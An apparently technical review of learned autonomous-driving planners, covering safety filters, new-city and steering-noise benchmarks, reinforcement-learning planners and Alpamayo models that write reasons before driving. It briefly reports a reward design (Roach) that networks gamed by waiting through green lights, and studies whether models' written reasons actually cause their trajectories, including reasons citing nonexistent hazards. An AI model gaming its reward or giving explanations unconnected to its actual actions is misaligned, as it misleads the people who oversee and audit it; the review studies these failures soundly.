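PC-Diffuser has a safety proof but still crashed in seven scenes. The proof assumes that the car can drop to zero speed at once, but a car braking hard from 10 metres per second needs more than a second and about 6 metres to stop. Standing still isn't always safe either, because another car may keep coming. When no available speed meets the barrier condition, the filter uses slack variables, which let it break the condition at a penalty. It then returns the least bad speed, which may be unsafe. A car on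 the road would need a separate fallback for these cases.

The paper's formula for the change in h also leaves out the other car's motion. If the other car approaches at 2 metres per second and the spare gap is 10 metres, the correct limit in the earlier example is 3 metres per second, but this formula would give 5. The filter recomputes the distance at each planned moment from the other car's predicted position, so it responds to the motion, but late.

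Those predicted positions come from Diffusion Planner, which may predict too often that the oncoming car will yield, as in the merging example. The filter would then overestimate the gap and allow too high a speed, as it did when the obstacle's position was wrong by 4 metres.

PC-Diffuser attributes most of the remaining crashes to nuPlan's simulated traffic. At intersections, cars that follow the IDM formula arrive from several directions and trap the ego vehicle. More realistic drivers would probably avoid some of these crashes. But the filter can only change the speed along a given path, so it can't steer the ego vehicle out once other cars have boxed it in. The paper also acknowledges that the filter reacts to other drivers and has little ability to anticipate how they will respond.

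### Changing the path or the cost

*BridgeGuard* (October 2026) corrects the path and keeps the speed, the reverse of PC-Diffuser. Its trained network uses the planner's camera and laser features to estimate how far a point will be inside another vehicle at a given moment, up to half a second ahead. At each denoising step, the program fits a smooth curve to the planned path and adjusts the curve's three coefficients to reduce the predicted overlap. The table gives results on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive with and without this correction.

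| Base planner | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| BridgeDrive | 87.99 → 90.88 | 74.99% → 76.36% |
| DiffusionDrive, adapted | 80.79 → 90.46 | 58.18% → 74.09% |
| BridgeDrive, trained on LEAD data | 96.34 → 96.76 | 89.25% → 89.78% |

The correction helped the weaker planner most, with a gain of about 35 routes out of 220, compared with three in the first row. Training BridgeDrive on the LEAD data raised its driving score by about 8 points, nearly three times the gain from the safety correction. With that training, the correction added 0.42 points, less than the reported spread between runs.

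Steering at a fixed speed can't stop a car from hitting a wall across the whole road, as in the Fail2Drive tests. BridgeGuard's safety proof also describes an idealised process in which the correction grows without limit towards the end of denoising, whereas the actual program uses a finite correction and a learned estimate of the obstacles. The researchers state that the guarantee doesn't carry over directly to the program. The correction can also be weak deep inside an obstacle, where the plan is most wrong.

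*G2DP* (June 2026) keeps guidance as a soft penalty but calculates it differently. For every tenth of a second over the next three seconds, a network predicts the probability that each 25-centimetre square of the road will be occupied. The penalty is the average of the 15 highest probabilities under the car's outline at each moment, summed over the plan. The paper includes one numerical comparison of the same planner with and without guidance, on Test14-hard with replayed traffic.

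| Guidance | Overall score | Collision avoidance | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.70 | 89.24 | 93.38 |
| Distance to other vehicles, using their true future positions | 74.74 | 89.88 | 83.25 |
| Predicted occupancy | 80.05 | 92.83 | 91.92 |

Better forecasts alone would not make guidance reliable. Even with the other vehicles' true future positions, a distance-based penalty barely improved collision avoidance and made the ride much less comfortable. The occupancy cost removed about a third of the shortfall in collision avoidance. It also includes a small reward for progress along the route. Without that reward, the car braked too cautiously and other vehicles hit it from behind more often, so slowing down can cause collisions, at least when the traffic doesn't react.

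With reacting traffic, a soft penalty and a barrier condition gave similar overall scores.

| Planner | Val14 | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 82.80 | 69.22 |
| *G2DP* | 83.91 | 73.91 |
| *G2DP*, without past movements as input | 86.67 | 77.61 |
| *PC-Diffuser* | 88 | 78 |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | 92.90 | 82.00 |

Much of *G2DP*'s improvement came from withholding the vehicles' past movements from the network, a change unrelated to guidance. Rule-based refinement scored highest on both sets, but *PC-Diffuser* excludes it from the comparison because such refinement uses the simulated traffic's own driving formula or tries several proposals in simulation. These overall scores combine collisions with progress and comfort, so they don't show which method crashes least.

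### Does the trajectory prior make the constraint possible?

Most of PC-Diffuser's improvement doesn't depend on the prior. Applying the filter once, to the finished plan, cut the collision rate from 100% to 16.91%. That version needs only one trajectory for the ego vehicle, which any planner that outputs trajectories could supply, and forecasts for the other vehicles, which could come from a separate forecaster. A policy that outputs only throttle and steering has no long plan for the filter to check, but a filter like that of Jang and colleagues, which corrects only the next action, could still be applied to it.

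Rule-based refinement also works with other kinds of planner. *G2DP* reports that it raises the score of PLUTO, a learned planner that isn't a diffusion model, from 78.11 to 92.06 on Val14 with reacting traffic. This is a larger gain than the 10 points it gives Diffusion Planner.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) puts a filter outside the generative model. The filter computes a trajectory from the actions that a robot's diffusion policy generates, and brakes along that trajectory when a person might be in the way. To allow for uncertainty, it checks the whole set of positions that the robot and its surroundings could reach. It preserved the policy's success rate and achieved up to 68% better task success than methods that react from moment to moment, such as control barrier functions. The tests involved robots working near people, where stopping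 is usually safe, whereas a car that stops in a junction may still be in danger.

A distribution lets the planner adapt to the constraint. Feeding the correction back at every denoising step, instead of filtering once at the end, lowered the collision rate from 16.91% to 10.29% and raised the score from 47 to 59. The filter also had to break its condition less often as denoising went on, so the network was producing plans that needed less correction. But the drop in collisions is only four or five scenes, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

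A distribution can also supply another plan when the first one fails. If a plan to go through the junction can't meet the condition, the planner could draw new samples until one has the car wait at the line. PC-Diffuser doesn't do this, because it repairs a single sample. A planner with one output could only brake. Having only that fallback lowered *AutoAgent0*'s success rate until its developers added other manoeuvres.

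The filter also makes part of the decision easier to explain. An engineer can record which vehicle limited the speed, at which moment in the plan and by how much. This explanation comes from the barrier condition, so it would be just as clear with a planner that has no prior. Feedback makes it harder to follow, because an early correction may lead the network to a plan that waits, leaving the filter little to change at the last step. To see why the car waited, the engineer would need the corrections from all the denoising steps.

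## New cities and imperfect steering: the Shift and Drift tests

The nuPlan scores for Diffusion Planner and PC-Diffuser come from the same four cities as the training data, and the simulated car carries out every command exactly. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, released in July 2026, that tests planners in five cities that were not in their training data and separately adds random errors to steering and acceleration. The benchmark includes CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network drives in simulation, receives a score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards.

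### Drone recordings from five cities

The 1,182 new scenes come from drone recordings of Sindelfingen (490 scenes), Stuttgart (206), Munich (205), Berlin (101) and San Francisco (180). They include pedestrian areas and parking lots, with many more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's usual scenes. A drone also records road users that a car's sensors would miss. If a van hides a cyclist from the recording car, the cyclist is missing from a simulation built from that recording, and a planner that leaves the recorded route can drive through that spot without penalty.

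A drone recording has no ego vehicle, so the researchers gave that role to each suitable moving car in turn. Each scene has 3 seconds of history and 15 seconds of driving. The researchers converted the maps to nuPlan's format and dropped scenes in which the replayed human driver crashed, left the road or made too little progress. This filtering is why the human drivers have a perfect collision record in the table.

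The table shows closed-loop scores with replayed traffic. Progress is the distance covered along the route relative to the human driver's. PLUTO's scores include its rule-based refinement.

| Planner | nuPlan cities (Val14) | New cities | Munich | Sindelfingen | No at-fault collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 34.00 | 29.24 | 28.84 | 86.04% | 36% |
| PLUTO | 92.88 | 36.74 | 45.57 | 11.94 | 88.98% | 39% |
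| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 37.49 | 21.50 | 49.16 | 78.93% | 49% |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.84 | 48.07 | 57.02 | 27.22 | 89.25% | 50% |
| CaRL | 93.87 | 72.57 | 57.59 | 73.51 | 89.25% | 83% |
| Replay of the human driver | 96.39 | 90.71 | 90.00 | 88.35 | 100% | 99% |

Diffusion Planner lost 58% of its score, almost as much as PlanTF, which has no diffusion prior and lost 60%. PDM-Closed lost 48% and CaRL 23%. Diffusion Planner's small lead over PlanTF comes entirely from Sindelfingen, which supplies 41% of the scenes. PlanTF scored higher in each of the other four cities, averaging 37.7 over those scenes compared with Diffusion Planner's 29.2. Learning a distribution over trajectories did not make the planner noticeably more robust to new cities.

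Sindelfingen also accounts for most of CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed. CaRL leads by 24.5 points overall, but by about 9 points in the other four cities taken together and by less than one point in Munich.

Many of the lost points come from cars that hardly moved. Diffusion Planner covered at least a fifth of the human driver's distance in only 63% of scenes, and PlanTF in 52%, compared with 91% for CaRL. A car that stands still has few chances to hit anything, so PlanTF's collision record is less impressive than it looks. Diffusion Planner is easier to compare with PDM-Closed, which made nearly the same progress but had at-fault collisions in 11% of scenes, against Diffusion Planner's 21%. CaRL matched PDM-Closed's collision rate while driving much further.

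When the other vehicles react, CaRL's advantage shrinks. It scored 70.27, PLUTO 63.03, and the other three planners between 49 and 50. CaRL avoided at-fault collisions in 84.43% of these scenes, less often than PDM-Closed (90.10%) and PLUTO (89.33%). Diffusion Planner was again the lowest, at 71.99%. The simulated traffic may cause some of these collisions, because even a replay of the human drivers, who did not crash in reality, avoided at-fault collisions in only 78.25% of scenes.

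Diffusion Planner scored only 36.80 in San Francisco, so German driving habits can't fully explain the drops in score. Fail2Drive changes one thing at a time, but here the roads, crowds and local customs all change together, and Canevaro and colleagues leave separating their effects to future work. Another possible cause is the map conversion used for all five cities, since a network may perform badly when lanes are drawn in a slightly unfamiliar way, even on an ordinary street.

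### Independent and correlated errors

The second test adds errors to the commanded acceleration and to the rate at which the steering turns. With independent noise, the simulator draws a new error every tenth of a second, unrelated to the one before. It resembles a shaky hand, and the errors partly cancel out. With correlated noise, each error carries over part of the previous one, as with a crosswind or a misaligned wheel:

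next error = 0.8 × current error + 0.32 × σ × (a new random number).

σ sets the strength of the noise, and the random number comes from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. An error to the left tends to last about half a second. At the strongest setting, σ is 1.5 metres per second squared for acceleration and 0.3 radians (17 degrees) per second for steering.

The independent and correlated noise use the same values of σ, but the typical error is σ in the independent version and only about half of σ in the correlated version. The correlated errors still push the car further because they cancel each other out less. If nothing corrected the errors, the strongest setting would typically change the car's speed over ten seconds by about 1.5 metres per second with independent noise and about 2.3 with correlated noise.

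The table shows the scores at the strongest setting, with replayed traffic.

| Planner | nuPlan, no noise | nuPlan, independent | nuPlan, correlated | New cities, no noise | New cities, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 51.97 | 42.69 | 34.00 | 23.07 |
| PLUTO | 92.88 | 67.87 | 63.39 | 36.74 | 29.77 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 63.40 | 52.90 | 37.49 | 30.03 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 76.46 | 70.45 | 48.07 | 40.93 |
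| CaRL | 93.87 | 88.40 | 87.08 | 72.57 | 68.63 |

On familiar roads, correlated noise lowered Diffusion Planner's score by 37 points and CaRL's by 7. In one run, Diffusion Planner drifted from the centre of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic. It had trained on examples of recovering from small errors, but those examples came from a fixed procedure, not from the planner's own mistakes. PlanTF lost somewhat more, 42 points, although Diffusion Planner's results varied by about 7.5 points between random seeds.

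The scores don't clearly support the claim in *Shift & Drift* that the noise compounds the problem of new cities. Correlated noise cut Diffusion Planner's score by 41% on nuPlan but by only 20% in the new cities, probably because many of the new scenes already scored zero without noise.

### Why did CaRL hold up better?

*CaRL* uses a simple reward. At each moment, the car earns

reward = share of the route just completed × penalty factors − T.

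The whole route is worth 100 points. The penalty factors are 1 in normal driving and lower during lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the drive, with T = 1. A car that crashes 40% of the way along therefore scores at most 39 points, and most of the points lost to the crash are those for the rest of the route.

An older reward design, Roach, shows how a reward can go wrong. It paid the car at every moment for matching a recommended speed, which is zero at a red light. Some networks trained this way learned to wait through green lights, because the next red light would bring more easy points. CaRL's route reward has a fixed total, which removes that incentive. (For nuPlan, the researchers added a small bonus for every moment without a serious fault, because the simulation continues after the car has finished its route.)

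CaRL was trained to make progress without collisions, which is much the same as what nuPlan's score measures. The imitation planners were trained to match recorded driving, so the comparison favours CaRL. But PDM-Closed also chooses its plans with a measure close to nuPlan's own, and it lost almost half its score in the new cities. An objective close to the score is not enough if the planner has too few options. PDM-Closed's proposals all follow a lane, whereas CaRL passed parked vehicles by using the opposite lane.

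That manoeuvre may also have benefited from the looser limits in the new cities. A car there fails a scene for leaving the road by more than 3 metres, instead of 0.3, and for driving more than 10 metres against the traffic, instead of 6. The required time to a possible collision is 0.5 seconds, instead of 1. Canevaro and colleagues had a good reason to loosen the limits, because with the original ones the human drivers' score fell from about 90 to 65. However, they don't report any planner's score under the original limits, so it is unclear whether the change helped some planners more than others.

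The noise test also resembles CaRL's training. Reinforcement learning randomly varies the network's actions, so the car often goes slightly off course and the network learns which actions bring it back. CaRL collected 500 million samples this way on nuPlan, in both replayed and reacting traffic. DAgger provides a similar benefit through an expert's corrections.

CaRL takes an overhead image of the scene and outputs only the next driving command, while PlanTF and Diffusion Planner take lists of objects and lane points and output trajectories. CaRL coped best with new cities but gives engineers the least to examine, since its output is as hard to inspect as that of an end-to-end policy.

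Reinforcement learning doesn't always win by so much. In CARLA, *CaRL* scored 64 on a set of long routes, only 2 points more than PlanT, a network trained to copy a rule-based planner. The rule-based planner scored 73, but it had extra information about the scenarios. Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark can't separate the effects of the reward, the closed-loop training and the planner's flexibility.

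### DriveMLP: one network trained in two ways

*DriveMLP* comes closer to separating them. In this paper from October 2026, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, trained a small network both by copying and by reinforcement learning, and replaced CaRL's kind of reward with closeness to the recorded human driver:

reward = 0.7 × e^(−δ/(3κ)) + 0.3 × e^(−|Δv|/4).

Here δ is the car's distance from where the human driver was at that moment, κ is how far the human driver moved in the last step, and Δv is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first exponential is 0.72 when δ equals κ and 0.37 when δ is three times κ. The network still learns to imitate, but training scores it at the positions its own actions have led to. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, so the human driver's trajectory remains a sensible target as long as the car stays fairly close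 to it.

On Val14, the copied version scored 53.64 with replayed traffic and 32.36 with reacting traffic. The same network trained in closed loop scored 90.38 and 86.51. Since the reward doesn't include progress, comfort or speed limits, its overlap with nuPlan's measures can't explain most of this gain. The reward still includes some rules, which end a drive with a penalty if the car crashes, leaves the road or departs too far from the human driver's speed. Without the collision rule, the score with reacting traffic falls to 79.14.

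The 54-point gain overstates the value of closed-loop training because the version trained by copying was a weak baseline. PlanTF, which also learns by copying, scores 76.95 in the same test. The researchers then took the parts of three existing planners that process the scene, gave them a single driving command as output, and trained them in closed loop. Scores rose by 1.3 points for PlanTF, 5.3 for PLUTO without its rules, and 3.3 for Diffusion Planner, even with its diffusion process removed.

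Closed-loop training also changed how the network used information about the car's own motion. Speed and acceleration inputs had made Diffusion Planner drive worse, probably by encouraging a shortcut. In *DriveMLP*, adding these inputs slightly lowered the score of the network trained by imitation, from 54.90 to 53.64, but raised the closed-loop version's from 78.79 to 90.38. Closed-loop training penalizes the driving errors that such a shortcut causes, which pushes the network toward a better rule.

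With reacting traffic, the small network scored 4 to 5 points higher than Diffusion Planner on the three standard sets and also beat a more recent flow-matching planner. It ran 26 times as fast as Diffusion Planner. With replayed traffic, it scored about the same as the generative planners on two sets and roughly 3 points lower on Test14. On interPlan's 80 difficult interactions, it scored 37.07, compared with 24.71 for Diffusion Planner and 49.27 for PLUTO without its rules.

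These tests provide little evidence about new places. The closest they come is testing the start of a left turn, a type of scene missing from nuPlan's training scenes. On these scenes in Val14, with reacting traffic, the small network scored 74.08 and Diffusion Planner 72.49, which is practically the same. In a noise test, the small network stayed above 82 while Diffusion Planner dropped to nearly 40. Closed-loop training clearly helped with the car's own errors, but whether it helped with unfamiliar situations is much less clear.

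End-to-end policies can benefit from closed-loop training too. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to drive in scenes reconstructed from recordings. Five rounds of closed-loop training raised its score by 0.142 over offline training alone, well above the smallest difference the test could detect (0.02 to 0.034). Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. Visiting new states helped only if the training also gave the policy a target or a penalty in those states.

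### Changing only the output

Isolating what a distribution contributes requires keeping the rest of the planner the same. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues came close to this in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), using a camera-based planner in CARLA. They tested it with single-answer and diffusion outputs, each predicting either a trajectory or a path with a separate target speed. The table gives success rates on the 220 Bench2Drive routes.

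| What the planner predicts | Single answer | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 51.7% | 56.2% |
| Path and separate speed | 57.4% | 59.4% |

Diffusion added 4.5 points when the planner predicted trajectories, about as much as that result varied between runs, and 2 points when it predicted path and speed separately. The single-answer planner gained more from separating path and speed than from diffusion. Compressing the planner's overhead view of the scene and masking its edges helped more than either change, raising success from 36% to 57%, apparently because the network could no longer rely on irrelevant landmarks.

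The benefit of diffusion also depended on the amount of training data. With little data, the single-answer planner was slightly better. After about 8,000 training scenes, its improvement slowed, while the diffusion planner kept improving at the same rate and finished well ahead. A comparison on a small dataset could miss this benefit. These tests did not include a new city, so they don't show whether diffusion would also help there.

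*Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Rodríguez-Vidal, Porres et al., 2026) made a similar change to a policy that outputs throttle, steering and brake. With the same cameras and image network, the driving score on Bench2Drive was 67.45 for a single answer and 70.14 for one diffusion sample. Choosing, from ten samples, the one closest on average to the others raised the score to 77.90. On a smaller set of validation routes, one sample gave almost no gain (75.23 against 74.99), but choosing among ten gave 82.88.

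Most of the benefit thus came from having several candidates to choose from. Averaging the ten candidates was less effective, because the average of braking and accelerating can be coasting. Randomly switching off some of the single-answer network's units to vary its outputs made it drive worse, even with the same selection rule.

This policy shows that a distribution doesn't have to be over trajectories. When the researchers had it predict several future commands but carry out only the first, the score fell steadily, from 82.88 with one command to 45.19 with ten. That result may be specific to their network, but it is a reason not to assume that a longer plan always improves the driving.

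### A flow-matching planner on unfamiliar roads

*Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (May 2026) reports much better results outside the training data than *Shift & Drift*. Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues trained a planner on about 35 hours of simulated driving on the streets and roundabouts of Parma, Italy, and tested it on highways and other parts of the city. The planner crashed in 3.75% of the familiar drives and 2.75% of the unfamiliar ones.

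Ceresini and colleagues credit the overhead view of the scene and the smoothness of what flow matching learns. The experiment can't confirm this, because they tested no other planner on the same roads. They point out themselves that highways have fewer difficult decisions. The simulator and the rules that governed the other drivers also stayed the same, and with only 100 unfamiliar drives, the difference between the two crash rates could easily be chance. (A rate of 2.75% isn't a whole number of crashes in 100 drives, so it may be an average over several runs.)

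The planner doesn't sample from its distribution. Flow matching normally starts from random noise, but this planner always starts from zero, so the same scene always gives the same plan. This makes the comparison between one step and ten steps more informative than it seems. The network learns to predict the recorded controls minus the starting noise. With zero noise and a single step, the ideal result is the average of the recorded controls for that scene, as in ordinary imitation with squared error. With ten steps, the plan can instead converge on one of the options.

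| Steps | Crashes, familiar roads | Crashes, unfamiliar roads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.25% | 7% |
| 10 | 3.75% | 2.75% |

Using ten steps instead of one cut crashes by about 60% on both familiar and unfamiliar roads, so the generative method seemed to improve the driving by a similar proportion on each. The comparison is imperfect because a network trained only to predict the average might predict it better than this one does in a single step.

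### Reinforcement learning applied to a trajectory prior

Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) combined a trajectory prior with reinforcement learning in *Plan-R1*. They first trained a network to predict the movements of all vehicles as sequences of short motion segments, much as a language model predicts words. This gives a probability distribution over trajectories. They then copied this network for the ego vehicle and trained the copy by reinforcement learning, while the unchanged original simulated how the other drivers would respond.

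The reward is zero if the car crashes or leaves the road, and otherwise depends on comfort, progress and the speed limit. Another term penalises the copy for moving too far from the original distribution, which keeps the driving humanlike. On Test14, this second stage raised the score from 85.61 to 91.23 with replayed traffic and from 82.81 to 90.04 with reacting traffic. Doubling the size of the original network, without reinforcement learning, raised the reacting-traffic score only to 84.94.

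This training can correct faults that the prior learned from people. For example, more than 10% of nuPlan's training scenes contain speeding. After the second stage, the speed-limit compliance score rose from 96.57 to 99.45.

GRPO, a standard training method, can give a small gain in comfort as much weight as avoiding a crash. It samples a group of trajectories for each scene, subtracts the group's average reward from each trajectory's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that in one scene half the trajectories crash and score 0, while the others score 0.9. In another scene all are safe, and half score 0.88 and half 0.90 because of small differences in comfort. The resulting values are −1 and +1 in both scenes, so the training signal is equally strong.

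Nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation, so these small differences dominated. Standard GRPO improved the overall score but lowered collision avoidance from 94.83 to 93.87. Tang, Kan and their co-authors instead divided every group by the same constant, which made the push in the crash scene 45 times as strong as in the comfort scene. Collision avoidance then rose to 97.32. The gain over the original prior amounts to only six or seven scenes out of 261.

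The reward in *Plan-R1* resembles nuPlan's score even more closely than CaRL's does, and these results come from nuPlan's own cities. They show that reinforcement learning can improve a trajectory prior on a familiar test, but not that the improved prior would beat Diffusion Planner in Munich. On Val14 with reacting traffic, Plan-R1 scores 87.69 and DriveMLP 86.51, while CaRL's own paper reports 90.6 for CaRL. All three trained in closed loop, and their scores are close even though only Plan-R1 predicts whole trajectories.

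Plan-R1 keeps more for an engineer to inspect than the other two, but after the second stage, a high probability no longer means that a human driver would probably do the same, because the reward has changed the distribution. An engineer could compare the trained copy with the unchanged one, which still holds the original probabilities. For example, if most recorded drivers rolled through a stop sign and the reward penalised this, a full stop might be unlikely under the original copy and likely under the trained one. The difference would show that the car stopped because of the reward rather than the recorded driving.

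## What a planner's outputs explain: Alpamayo-R1

Comparing Plan-R1's two copies would not show what in the scene made the car stop. Some newer planners write a reason in words. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA planner that writes a short explanation, for example that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers, and then generates a trajectory. A passenger can understand that explanation, unlike a log-likelihood, but it may not be the actual reason the car moved right.

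### A written reason and a separate trajectory decoder

Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces both text and driving. Its largest part, a language model called Cosmos-Reason, receives camera images and the car's recent motion and writes the reason. A smaller network, the decoder, then generates the trajectory by flow matching. It needs only five or ten steps to produce 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, one pair for each tenth of a second. A simple vehicle model converts these into positions. Different starting noise gives different trajectories, so the decoder is a trajectory prior that takes the written reason as an extra input:

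p(reason, trajectory | scene) = p(reason | scene) × p(trajectory | scene, reason).

The last factor depends on the scene as well as the reason. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the decoder can draw at every layer on everything the language model has processed, including the images and past motion. This design doesn't force the decoder to use the reason. A decoder that received only the reason would have to use it, but a sentence of about 40 tokens (words or parts of words) can't describe the position of every car and kerb.

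NVIDIA also tried a version with the same model size and training data that produced the trajectory as a few discrete tokens. In simulation, the car averaged 0.59 km between at-fault events with tokens and 1.27 km with flow matching. Acceleration was within a comfortable range in 44% of the token trajectories and 97% of the flow-matching ones. Both versions learn a distribution over trajectories, so the gain comes from how the model represents and generates them.

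### Reasons written after the drive

NVIDIA built a dataset of 700,000 labelled video segments to teach the model to write reasons. For most driving events, the labelled moment is half a second before the driver starts to react. Human annotators first watch the two seconds before that moment and list what might affect the driver's decision. They then watch the next six seconds, choose the decision from a fixed list (such as yielding or changing lanes) and write a reason using only the causes already listed. This order keeps them from citing anything that happened after the labelled moment.

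People labelled about a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest, using the recorded trajectory as an extra input. Nobody asked the drivers for their reasons, so the labels are plausible reconstructions made with knowledge of what the driver did. If a driver slowed for a noise that the cameras could not record, the label might give the car ahead as the reason.

NVIDIA checked labels on 2,000 samples by having GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about the decision, its causes and the link between them. GPT-5's judgements matched human judgements 92% of the time. The structured labels scored more than twice as high on cause and effect as free-form descriptions. These checks measure whether a reason is plausible given the video, and the language model likewise learns only to imitate plausible reasons.

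### Training the reason and the trajectory to agree

After imitation training, the reason and the trajectory often disagreed. In one example, the reason described the car stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but in the planned trajectory the car stopped and never moved off. NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning with a reward for agreement between the two. A program converts the trajectory into simple actions, such as slowing down or steering left, and uses rules to extract the intended behaviour from the reason. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise. Another model grades the reason from 0 to 5 against the label. A further reward covers the trajectory's safety and quality.

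The table shows the effect on a small version with 0.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network). The agreement score runs from 0 to 1.

| Training | Grade of the reason | Agreement | Average distance from human trajectory | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reward for good reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
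| Rewards for good reasons, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the quality of the reasons raised their grade from 3.1 to 4.5 but lowered their agreement with the model's driving from 0.62 to 0.53. Someone who read only the reasons would have preferred this version.

Training raised the score to 0.85, so it can largely correct the mismatch, at least by this measure. But the reward apparently used the same matching rules as the score, so the model was trained on what the score measures. The reinforcement learning also used trajectories that the language model generated as tokens, whereas the car follows the decoder's trajectory, so the improvement may not fully carry over to the decoder. And agreement doesn't show that the reason influenced the action, because a red light can lead the language model to write "stop" and separately lead the decoder to plan a stop.

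### Driving with and without reasons

NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a baseline fine-tuned on the same scenes to predict only trajectories. Both drove through 75 difficult scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives and renders new camera views as the car moves. The other road users replayed their recorded movements.

| Model | Left the road | Close encounters | Distance between events | Distance, at-fault events only |
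|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasons | 17% ± 3 | 4% ± 3 | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.86 km ± 0.11 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 11% ± 2 | 3% ± 2 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |

Alpamayo-R1 left the road less often, but its rate of close encounters differed by less than one scene in 75, and the distance between at-fault events hardly changed. NVIDIA also reports that a test vehicle drove through city streets without human intervention, but the demonstration doesn't provide a failure rate.

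In open-loop tests on difficult scenes, the closest of six sampled trajectories was on average 0.994 metres from the human one when the model wrote no reasons and 0.868 metres when it did. Writing only the names of the manoeuvres reduced the distance to 0.928 metres, about half as large an improvement, so training on a description of the manoeuvre helped even when the description contained no causes.

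A planner doesn't need to write out its reasons to drive well. In November 2026, the research group KE:SAI released a camera-based policy with 68 million parameters, trained in under a day on eight graphics processors. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that the policy scored higher in AlpaSim than both Alpamayo 1, the public release of Alpamayo-R1, and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5.

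In August 2026, NVIDIA released a much larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, with 34 billion parameters. On 913 AlpaSim scenes, NVIDIA reports a score of 1.50 ± 0.13, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for a version of Alpamayo 1.5. Its reasons received a grade of 0.433, compared with 0.414 for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.502 for GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model. NVIDIA's announcement does not include how often the reasons agree with the trajectories.

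The newest model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, has 2 billion parameters and runs on a computer in the car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in closed-loop simulation improved the model's driving by 48.9%. The model writes a reason only when needed. Writing the reason took 70 of the 99 milliseconds Alpamayo-R1 needed for each plan, so skipping it saves a lot of time. But an investigator may then find no written reason for a crash that began in seemingly routine driving.

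### Does changing the reason change the driving?

An explanation is faithful if changing the stated reason changes the action accordingly. Suppose the model writes that it will yield to the oncoming car at the left turn, and it plans a trajectory in which the car waits. An engineer can replace that sentence with "The road is clear" and run the decoder again on the same images. If the car still waits in the new trajectory, the original sentence did not cause it to wait.

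Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited the reason each model gave and measured how far the trajectory moved, averaged over its length. Any rewording can move a trajectory slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they measured the effect of blanking the cameras. The table gives the results in metres for the three models they tested on 349 recorded driving events. AutoVLA is a model from another research group.

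| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason deleted | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.005 |
| Reason replaced with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Decision rewritten to a different one | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Decision negated with a fixed template | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

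AutoVLA's output changed more when its text was removed than when the text's meaning was changed. Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern, with a false decision moving its trajectory by about half a metre or more, while deleting the reason had hardly more effect than rewording it. The decoder could apparently produce nearly the same plan from the images and past motion alone, so the reason the model normally writes adds little.

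Even the most effective text edit moved Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. Manalu and colleagues take this as a sign of weak coupling between the text and the trajectory, but blanking the cameras removes all view of the road, while the correct response to an edit may be small. Moving around a parked truck, for example, may take less than a metre. The figures also measure only how far the trajectory moved, not whether it moved in the direction the new text described. Nor should the decoder always follow the text, since a safe planner should disregard a false statement that the road is clear when the cameras show a pedestrian.

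*VLADriveBench* (2026) measured the direction of the response on an empty road in CARLA and found that Alpamayo 1.5 follows its text more closely. Inserting a reason to brake had an effect of about one standard deviation in the right direction, and inserting a reason to accelerate had an effect of 0.6 standard deviations the other way. When the text repeatedly mentioned a nonexistent car ahead, the model's car had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal after 5.9 seconds. On another empty route, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that were not there, got stuck, and failed to finish in all four trials. These false reasons may have helped to stop it, since inserted text can slow it.

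The text had a three to five times weaker effect on Alpamayo-R1. *VLADriveBench* attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, since the public Alpamayo-R1 model was trained only by imitation. But NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026) also lists a newer language model, which could explain some of the difference.

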